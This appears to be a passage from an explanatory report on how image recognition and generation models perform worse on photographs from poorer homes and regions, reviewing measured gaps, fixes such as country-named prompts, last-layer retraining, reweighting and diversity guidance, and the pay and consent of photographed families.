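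Online studies reach some people much more easily than others. All of Hall and colleagues' annotators were fluent in English, and Basu and colleagues found theirs on Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Both groups probably had a larger share of educated city dwellers than their countries' populations do. A better panel would include people from several parts of a country and several income levels, and the auditor would report each group's answers separately.

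### What developers report

Developers could make outside audits easier by publishing results by region and income when they release a model. Two release papers from 2025 include such results, both for recognition models. An appendix to *DINOv3* gives the accuracy of Meta's 7-billion-parameter model for three income groups and four regions. *SigLIP 2*, from Google, reports the largest difference in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street, 28.1 to 33.3 percentage points depending on the version.

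*SigLIP 2* also compares eight versions with older SigLIP models of the same size and image resolution. The income gap was smaller in all eight, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the paper acknowledges "very minor benefits, or no benefits". The models improved much more at guessing where a photograph was taken. In one large version, accuracy at guessing a GeoDE photograph's region rose from 36.2% to 44.4%, while the income gap shrank by 0.9 points. The paper labels these guesses "GeoDE (region)", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for recognition accuracy in each region. The paper says Google also tested recognition accuracy by region, but its tables don't include those results.

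DINOv3's income gap of 21.3 points doesn't show that it serves poor homes better than SigLIP 2, because Meta trained a classifier on DINOv3's features before testing it, while Google used zero-shot classification. Meta's table is more informative because it gives each group's accuracy as well as the gap. Group accuracies also let readers catch mistakes, such as the wrong gap between Europe and Africa in *DINOv2* (2023).

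## Narrowing the gaps and checking that they narrowed

A fix can shrink a gap mainly by making the model worse for the group it served best. Suppose one has these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in poorer homes | 60% | 62% |
| Accuracy in richer homes | 80% | 70% |
| Absolute gap | 20 points | 8 points |
| Relative gap | 25% | 11% |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The gap narrowed by 12 points, but 10 of those points come from extra mistakes on photographs from richer homes, which philosophers call levelling down. On a hundred photographs from each group, the model now makes eight more mistakes in total, even though worst-group accuracy and every measure of the gap improve.

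A real improvement should meet four conditions:

- Accuracy rises in the group where the model does worst.
- The gap does not narrow mainly because other groups lose accuracy.
- The gain also appears on a second dataset that other people collected.
- The method works without knowing the user's country or income.

The last condition matters because many users would not want to supply this information. A method that does not meet it could still be useful in an app made for a single country.

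### Adding the place to the prompt

The cheapest fix for CLIP is to reword the labels. Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, changed "a photo of a stove" to "a photo of a stove in Burundi". They also had GPT-3, an older language model from OpenAI, list the features of each object in each country. As an example of what they wanted, they gave it a description of a Japanese bathtub (short, deep, square and next to a shower). CLIP then scores each object by its average similarity to the descriptions:

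$$s(c, I, g) = \frac{1}{|D_g(c)|}\sum_{d \in D_g(c)} \phi(I, d)$$

Here $D_g(c)$ is the set of descriptions of object c in country g, and φ is the similarity between image I and description d. The model picks the object with the highest average similarity, so a photograph doesn't have to match every description.

| Accuracy on Dollar Street (%) | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
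| Plain label | 64.3 | 46.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 |
| General descriptions, no country | 64.2 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
| Country name | 63.9 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Country name and local descriptions | 65.5 | 50.8 | 56.0 | 59.7 |

The combination narrowed the gap between Europe and Africa from 17.4 to 14.7 points, and accuracy fell only in the Americas, by 0.4 points. But general descriptions that named no country produced about half of the African gain and all of the Asian gain. With a slightly different version of CLIP, accuracy rose about equally in Europe and Africa, so the gap stayed at about 15 points. The country-specific prompts also don't meet the fourth condition, because someone has to supply the photograph's country.

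Buettner and colleagues avoid this problem in a second method, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with four vectors that CLIP learns from labelled photographs. They used 16 European photographs of each object. To keep CLIP from learning only what European objects look like, they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\cos(w_c, k_c)\right)$$

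The vector $w_c$ represents the learned label for object c, and $k_c$ is the average vector for descriptions of that object in 49 countries outside Europe. There are N objects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the averaging happens during training, the finished model needs no information about the user.

Accuracy rose by 2.8 points in Africa, 1.2 in Asia, 1.6 in the Americas and 0.4 in Europe compared with the best earlier method of this kind in each region. On GeoNet, with American training photographs, it rose by 1.3 points in Asia but fell by 1.1 in the United States. This method comes close to meeting all four conditions, but its effect is small. Accuracy on Dollar Street was still 16.4 points lower in Africa than in Europe.

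### Searching for photographs from poor homes

Place names seem to have a much larger effect when CLIP-style models search a collection. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, searched Dollar Street with prompts such as "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon". As in their earlier study, the list of results for each topic was as long as its number of photographs. These are the averages for prompts that named a poor country:

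| Recall (%) | Plain prompt | Poor country named |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter of photographs | 21.5 | 31.2 |
| Second quarter | 36.0 | 30.7 |
| Third quarter | 46.1 | 25.5 |
| Richest quarter | 44.4 | 21.9 |

The poorest quarter gained 9.7 points and the richest lost 22.5. Some loss is unavoidable because the list has a fixed length, so each added photograph displaces another. But average recall fell from 37.0% to 27.3%, so the longer prompts must also have brought in more pictures of the wrong objects. If photographs from poor homes had only displaced correct ones from richer homes, average recall would have stayed about the same.

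The results look better when each prompt names the country whose photographs are being scored. With OpenAI's CLIP, this raised average recall for lower-income homes from 25.4% to 45.0%. The higher figure is probably inflated. Dollar Street has 844 photographs of toilets but only 527 of any kind from Cameroon, so a search for "toilet from Cameroon" could achieve perfect recall for Cameroonian toilets by returning every Cameroonian photograph, including the beds and stoves. Buettner and colleagues' test avoids this problem because every label competing for a photograph includes the country's name, and their gains were only a few points.

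Adding "from a poor country" had a similar but weaker effect, raising recall by 7.2 points in the poorest quarter and lowering it by 15.7 in the richest. Even "from a rich country" lowered recall for the richest quarter, by 6.6 points. Nwatu and colleagues think that any added detail moves the model away from its default representation of an object, which comes from rich homes. Translating the prompt into a country's main language other than English reduced recall for lower-income homes in 35 of 39 countries, perhaps because the model handles those languages less well.

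Nwatu and colleagues suggest using these prompts to find photographs for more balanced datasets, and advise against favouring one group in services that affect everyone. Losing photographs from rich homes matters little when building a dataset, because developers already have plenty of them. Labels that describe an object's function suit ordinary searches better because they need no location, although the *Culture Affordance Atlas* reports that they can lower overall recall.

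### Training on photographs from poorer homes

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new labelled photographs, costs more but has produced the largest gains. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet on Dollar Street and raised its accuracy to about 75% in every income quartile. They report a gain of "as much as 65%", MLCommons reports 50% for items from lower-income households, and IEEE Spectrum says fine-tuning made ResNet "more than 50 percent more accurate". These figures make sense only as percentage points, because ready-made classifiers averaged 18.0% in the poorest quartile, and a relative increase of 50 percent would raise that only to 27%.

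Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, the part that turns features into labels, on Dollar Street photographs. This takes less computation than retraining the whole model. They also checked the approach on a second dataset.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, average accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Dollar Street, regional gap | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
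| GeoDE, average accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE, regional gap | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Part of the 53-point gain on Dollar Street surely comes from learning its labels, since the original model had to answer "soap dispenser" for soap. The GeoDE result is more convincing because those photographs come from different people and some show different kinds of objects. Every region's accuracy on GeoDE also rose by about five points or more, so a decline in the best-scoring regions can't explain the narrower gap. Before retraining, no region can have been above 70.3%, the average plus the whole gap, and afterwards none can have been below 75.3%, the average minus the whole gap.

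This fix meets all four conditions. Retraining only the last layer left the features unchanged, so the model must already have been extracting much of the information it needed to recognise objects in poorer homes. This is encouraging for developers, because retraining the last layer takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. They would still need to test the result on other photographs.

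General techniques for making classifiers more robust did less well. Richards and colleagues compared five of them, and four narrowed the regional gap on one dataset but widened it on the other. One of the four, training to rely less on texture, widened the gap on Dollar Street from 15.2 to 16.2 points, although *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* had found that this kind of training helped with some photographs from poor homes. Only AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each image, narrowed the gap on both datasets, from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE.

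### Giving poor homes more weight

A developer with few photographs from poor homes can give each one more weight in training. Jindal, Singh and Gadgil (2023), in *Classification for everyone*, fine-tuned two older classifiers on Dollar Street and divided the loss for each photograph by the household's income. A mistake on a photograph from a home with $50 a month counted 100 times as much as a mistake on one from a home with $5,000 a month. Accuracy varied less with income, but overall top-five accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.6% for one classifier and from 80.6% to 73.4% for the other.

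They also balanced the number of photographs across income bands by repeating some from bands with few images and dropping some from the others. One classifier then reached 96% on its training photographs but only 77% on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the repeated photographs.

Focal loss doesn't use income at all. It gives less weight to photographs that the model already classifies confidently:

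$$FL(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and the ordinary loss is −ln p. With γ = 2, a photograph with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with p = 0.3 keeps 49%. Jindal and colleagues preferred γ = 5, which gives easy photographs even less weight. Accuracy had ranged from 82.5% to 90% across income levels, and with focal loss it ranged from 82.5% to 87.5%. The gap narrowed only because the top of the range fell, so this is a case of levelling down.

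Even the unchanged lower figure may be too optimistic for the poorest homes, because Jindal and colleagues smoothed their results over ten income bands of $300 each. A single point can therefore combine homes whose incomes differ by almost $3,000.

### Adapting without local labels

Domain adaptation is meant to avoid the cost of labelling photographs from a new place. The model learns from labelled photographs from one place, such as the United States, and unlabelled ones from another, such as Asia. In a common version, a second network learns to predict from the model's features where a photograph was taken, while the model learns to produce features that make this impossible. The aim is for a classifier trained on the American features to work on the Asian ones too.

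Kalluri and colleagues tested eight such methods on GeoNet, for both objects and scenes, adapting models from American to Asian photographs and the reverse. None beat a model trained only on labelled photographs from the original region. For objects, going from American to Asian photographs, that model reached 37.0% accuracy and the eight methods ranged from 25.6% to 36.7%. A model trained on labelled Asian photographs reached 60.4%.

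The same methods work well when the images differ in style, such as photographs and drawings. Images from different places also differ in which objects are common and what those objects look like. If a method forces the American and Asian features to have the same overall distribution, it may match Asian monasteries with American baseball stadiums because both are common. This would explain why adaptation often made accuracy worse, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

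Jindal and colleagues found a similar failure across income levels. Their classifier was trained on photographs from homes with incomes above $600 a month. It was 86% accurate on photographs from those homes and 63% accurate on photographs from poorer ones. Adapting it with unlabelled photographs from the poorer homes did not produce useful features for them. Training on labelled photographs from the poorer homes raised accuracy there to 74%. In both studies, labelled local photographs helped far more than unlabelled ones.

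### Steering an image generator towards variety

Developers can also change a generator's pictures while it is making them, without retraining it. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, do this with a measure called the Vendi Score, which estimates how many different pictures a set effectively contains. It starts from a table K of the similarities between every pair of n pictures. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

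$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For two pictures with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical pictures (s = 1) have a score of 1, and completely different ones (s = 0) have a score of 2. With s = 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is about 1.65.

The method makes its pictures one at a time and keeps the finished ones in a memory. Suppose the prompt is "car in Africa" and the memory already contains several boxy SUVs. The next picture starts from random noise. At every fifth step, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like and uses CLIP's features to compare that estimate with the pictures in the memory. It then changes the unfinished picture slightly to raise the Vendi Score, perhaps making the car more like a sedan.

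Variety alone can produce strange shapes, or pictures with no car in them. The program therefore also compares the estimate with two real photographs of cars and moves the picture closer to them. If $s(z \mid y)$ is the generator's usual direction for the unfinished picture z and prompt y, the new direction is

$$s(z \mid y) + \alpha\,\nabla VS(\hat{x}, M) - \beta\,\nabla VS(\hat{x}, R)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated finished picture, M is the memory and R is the set of real photographs. The symbol ∇ means the direction that raises the score fastest. The minus sign makes the picture more like the real photographs, and α and β set the strength of the two effects.

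Askari Hemmat and colleagues scored the pictures with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| F1 (%) | No guidance | Memory only | Real photographs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, average | 36.4 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 45.5 |
| GeoDE, worst region | 32.2 | 35.6 | 42.7 | 44.4 |
| Dollar Street, average | 44.8 | 45.7 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| Dollar Street, worst region | 44.2 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 48.3 |

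With both kinds of guidance, the worst region improved by 12.2 points on GeoDE (Africa) and 4.1 on Dollar Street (Asia). African cars and cooking pots also looked less dilapidated. The averages on both datasets rose too, so levelling down does not explain the narrower gap on GeoDE, where the difference between the average and the worst region shrank from 4.2 to 1.1 points. On Dollar Street that difference grew from 0.6 to 1.4, although Askari Hemmat and colleagues describe the disparities there as much lower.

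Most of the gain came from the real photographs, which were drawn from the same collection used to score the results. Raising β could change the camera angle of generated cars to match the real photographs, so part of the gain may come from copying GeoDE's style of photography. A stricter test would take the examples from GeoDE and score the generated pictures against Dollar Street. A few strange pictures can also raise recall, and no human ratings back up the main results.

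The real photographs can come from regions other than the one in the prompt. Two photographs of each object, chosen at random from all regions, worked about as well as larger sets. The method doesn't need the user's location, but the developer must have access to the generator's internal steps and generate the pictures one at a time.

A simpler method makes the picture of a "car in Africa" less like what the generator associates with the word "Africa". It raised worst-region F1 on GeoDE to 40.1% without real photographs, which fits the earlier finding that naming a region often brings in a stereotype. Learning a new word for each object from four real photographs did worse, raising worst-region F1 on GeoDE only to 36.3% and lowering it on Dollar Street from 44.2% to 39.8%. Askari Hemmat and colleagues tested an older open latent diffusion model, so the gains may differ in size on current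 systems, especially those that rewrite prompts.

### Whether country names bring in stereotypes

Prompts with country names may replace one narrow idea of an object with another. For example, GPT-3's descriptions of homes mentioned mud mostly for African countries and balconies for European and Asian ones, so a flat in Nairobi with a balcony could match the European description better than the Kenyan one.

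Buettner and colleagues acknowledge that both CLIP and the language model may represent some countries in exaggerated or biased ways. Their method may tolerate some of this bias, because a photograph of a flat only has to match "home" better than "bed" or "stove", and accuracy in Africa did rise. But most of Dollar Street's African photographs come from poor homes, so a stereotype of poverty could raise the average accuracy while making the model worse for richer Africans.

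The searches by Nwatu and colleagues give some evidence of this. Prompts that named African countries raised recall for lower-income African homes by an average of 9.4 points and lowered it for higher-income ones by 5.4. Some of that drop may come from the fixed length of the list of search results. Still, a developer who uses country names should report results by income within each country, or average the descriptions over many countries, as Buettner and colleagues did in their trained version.

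### Pay and consent

Even if labelled photographs from poorer homes are the most effective remedy, the families photographed may get little in return. Dollar Street's licence lets companies use the photographs commercially, but the families received only a token gift. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues explain that the small gift kept participation voluntary, because photographers could not "buy" their way into a home.

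The concern is reasonable. At GeoDE's cost of $1.08 per picture, an average Dollar Street home with 95 pictures would have earned about $103. In the poorest home, that is nearly four months of one adult's consumption, and a family might find it hard to refuse. But that is also how much the family gave away by taking part unpaid. The photographers, apart from volunteers, were paid at local market rates, and the families' time seems to deserve payment too. A fixed payment for the visit, which the family keeps even if it refuses some or all of the photographs, would reduce the pressure while still paying the family.

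Consent is a separate problem. Families can ask for their pictures to be removed at any time, but the *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022) acknowledges that people may not have had machine learning in mind when they gave permission. It also reports no ethics board review and no analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it.

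The right to withdraw photographs gives families only limited protection. Some of the homes have no internet access, so a family may never learn how its pictures are being used. Removing a photograph from the official release also doesn't delete the copies that companies have downloaded or undo its effect on models already trained on it. Future collectors could ask separately for permission to publish photographs, to test models on them and to train models on them. A family could then let researchers check whether a model recognises its stove without letting every company train on pictures of its home.
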